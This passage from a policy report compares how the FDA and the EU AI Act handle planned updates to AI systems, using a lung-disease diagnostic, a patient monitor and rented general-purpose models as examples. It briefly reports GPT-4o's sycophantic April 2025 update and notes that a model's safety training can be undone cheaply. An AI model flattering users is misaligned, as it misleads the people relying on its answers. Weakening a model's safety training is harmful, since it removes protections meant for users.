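Ten points is a generous margin, though. If the share fell from 41% to 31%, the software would identify about a quarter fewer patients with the disease. IMVARIA based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1, so the uncertainty in the first study determined how much decline the company would tolerate in the second. With only 83 IPF patients, a much stricter test would have rejected many harmless updates. A larger study would have allowed a tighter margin but cost more.

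It is uncertain whether version 2 is more accurate. The versions disagreed on about 10 patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a much higher p-value, 1.00, from McNemar's test, apparently because they compared how often each version reported IPF, which was in 63 patients for both. That comparison can show whether a new version diagnoses the disease more often, but it does not measure accuracy.

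The update also did not improve detection of the hardest cases, patients with IPF whose lungs still worked fairly well. Each version identified only 11.8% of them.

Neither version was trained on data from these 300 patients. If IMVARIA tests later versions on them too, it will run the same risk as an insurer that reuses its stored claims every month. The FDA asks makers about this risk.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that without change plans, improvements like this could take years to reach patients. The gain for Fibresolve was small. The plan's value will be clearer if it allows a series of small gains or prevents the release of a version that would have done harm.

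### How common plans are and what outsiders can learn

Most new AI medical devices still have no change plan approved in advance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 AI devices from 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had one. More than half of those 28 were in radiology, where makers can store old scans and run every new version on them. A device that changes how a doctor treats a patient is harder to test this way, because stored records can't show what would have happened if the doctor had received different advice.

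The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the pass marks and how users will hear about updates. Makers can leave out trade secrets. It is unclear how many summaries contain all this, but many omit more basic facts, such as the race or ethnicity of the patients in their data, which only 26 of the 168 reported. A hospital that wants to know what its supplier may change should therefore ask for the plan itself before buying.

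### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's detailed requirements apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, data and human oversight.

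The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Article 43 adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The exemption does not explicitly cover a model that the provider retrains in-house and releases as a new version. But the definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes, so a provider that planned the retraining properly should not need the exemption.

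The FDA reviews every plan before authorising it, but under the EU's scheme the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most of the listed uses. This makes the EU's scheme weaker in one important respect, because a company that sells hiring software could write a very broad plan and approve it itself. Regulators can challenge the plan later, but by then the company may have released several updates under it.

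A deployer can also become responsible for a change. Under Article 25 it takes on a provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. The employer then needs a conformity assessment, technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system. If the employer uses the chatbot's model through an alias, the model's developer could change the system after the employer has assessed it. The employer would have to find out about the change and decide whether it is a substantial modification.

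A deployer that does not alter a high-risk system has lighter duties. Article 26 requires it to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, which must list any changes the provider has planned. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law.

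These duties would not cover every important system. The Act's list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not sorting home insurance claims by urgency, so the duties would probably not apply to the insurer with the monthly release procedure.

### Which EU duties apply, and the compute test

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on listed high-risk uses, and 2 August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the member states negotiated the proposal in 2026, so a deployer should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to its system. A postponement would also delay the repeat assessments and the deployer's monitoring duty, which are part of the high-risk rules.

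The duties for general-purpose models follow a separate timetable. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers of these models since 2 August 2026. Developers must keep their technical documentation up to date, which should include recording material changes to the model.

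A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a test based on computing power. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original:

computation for the modification / computation for the original model > 1/3

If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, a company modifying it would take on responsibility only if it used more than a third of that number, or 10²⁵ operations, which few companies could afford. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the guidelines instead use a third of the Act's threshold for that class of model. A company that exceeds the limit is responsible only for its modification, not for the whole model.

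The test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies from a developer's paperwork, but it poorly measures how much a model's behaviour has changed. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the test mainly concerns fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Rewriting a system prompt uses no training computation, yet the 2025 edits to Grok's prompt changed its answers to the public about politics. Someone could also undo a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original computation.

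The three triggers Abraham and Bucknall propose would depend on what changed in the system or its behaviour, not on the cost of changing it.

### A retrained model and a new measuring method

Suppose the maker of the patient monitor retrains its model every six months, as planned, and the new version produces fewer false alarms and misses no more patients than the margin allows. Under the FDA's scheme, the maker records the results, updates the labelling and releases the new version. Under the AI Act, the retraining is not a substantial modification if the provider included it in the first assessment. Both schemes work well here, provided the tests measure what matters to patients.

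Now suppose the maker leaves the model unchanged but changes what counts as a false alarm. The monitor sounds 200 alarms a week in a hospital, and doctors find nothing wrong with the patient in 100 cases. Under the new method, an alarm also counts as correct if the patient becomes unstable within the next six hours. That reclassifies 50 alarms, so the false alarm rate falls from 50% to 25% even though nurses hear the same 200 alarms.

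The new method may be reasonable, since an early warning can be useful, but it could also let a worse model pass. If the next version produced 140 false alarms by the old method and 90 by the new one, the maker could report an improvement on the original 100.

The FDA's scheme is fairly good at catching this when the maker uses the new method to justify an update. A plan specifies the reference standard, which is the best available evidence of each patient's true condition, and the maker has to follow the plan. In an FDA example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains the model as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The maker needs a new submission even though the plan covers the retraining.

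If the maker changes only the published figure, the plan doesn't apply, because the device hasn't changed. The labelling rules still apply, and a device with misleading labelling is misbranded. But the FDA would have to notice that the old and new figures came from different methods.

The AI Act has a similar gap. It defines a substantial modification as a change to the AI system, and a test in the provider's laboratory is not obviously part of that system. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions, so a careful deployer could spot the new definition by comparing the old and new instructions. If the measuring model runs inside the product, for example as a safety filter, replacing it does change the system and could be a substantial modification. The EU's tests for bank models catch such replacements more directly, because they compare the old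 and new models on the same portfolio.

One extra clause in a change plan could close the gap. It would require the maker to name the version of every grader, reference standard and definition that its pass marks depend on. Before replacing any of them, the maker would have to apply the old and new methods to the same stored cases and submit both sets of results. For the monitor, the results would show 100 false alarms by one method and 50 by the other, and the regulator could ask why.

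### Whether a general-purpose model can have a plan

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, invites comments on devices that use models able to produce text or images, but does not propose any policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering options that range from internal company records to authorisation before a change takes effect. The FDA mentions change plans as one way to manage anticipated changes, and also asks how device makers should detect changes to models they get from other companies.

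There are good reasons to doubt that a plan can work for a general-purpose model. The FDA wants a plan to list a few specific changes, each with its own tests, and to leave the device's intended use unchanged. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and a new version can change its behaviour in many of them at once. For instance, Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to write less also made it slightly worse at coding. Testers can also only test for faults they have thought of. OpenAI had no sycophancy test for new versions when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so a plan based on its existing tests would probably have allowed the release.

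New abilities are another difficulty. The patient monitor needed a new submission because it could now make one new kind of prediction. Developers release general-purpose models partly because the models can do new things, so a strict version of that rule would require a new submission for almost every major release.

The case in favour is that a change plan needs to cover only the particular device, not everything the underlying model can do. Suppose a company sells software that uses a rented model to draft discharge letters for hospital patients. Its plan could allow a new snapshot of the model if the letters list every medicine correctly, contain no invented diagnoses and are at least as good as those from the original version. The company could test this on stored records, then have doctors check the first few thousand live letters.

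The main obstacle is that the company doesn't control the model. The FDA expects a device maker to describe each modification and its retraining methods, but a company that rents a model may learn little more than the new version's name. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that device makers may have limited access to the model developer's confidential information, even though the model can affect refusals, output format and other features that matter for safety.

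The FDA has suggested that developers could voluntarily send such information to the agency in a "master file", which reviewers could consult when a maker applies to sell a device. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The file would help a reviewer understand the first version, but it would be useful for updates only if the developer revised it before each release and told every device maker that relied on it, which a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee.

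The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The most workable approach seems to be approving a plan for each defined use and requiring the device to stay on one model snapshot until the next has passed testing. The plan would specify what the device must do after any change of model, since the maker can't specify the change itself. This plan would be looser than Fibresolve's, so it would need broader tests and closer monitoring after release.

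A plan for the general-purpose model itself could still be useful for a few dangers that don't depend on how the model is used, such as help with making weapons. A regulator could let the developer release updates that stay below agreed limits on tests for these dangers, and require a review of any update that exceeds them. Passing would show only that the update had avoided those dangers, so the company using the model for discharge letters would still have to check the medicines.
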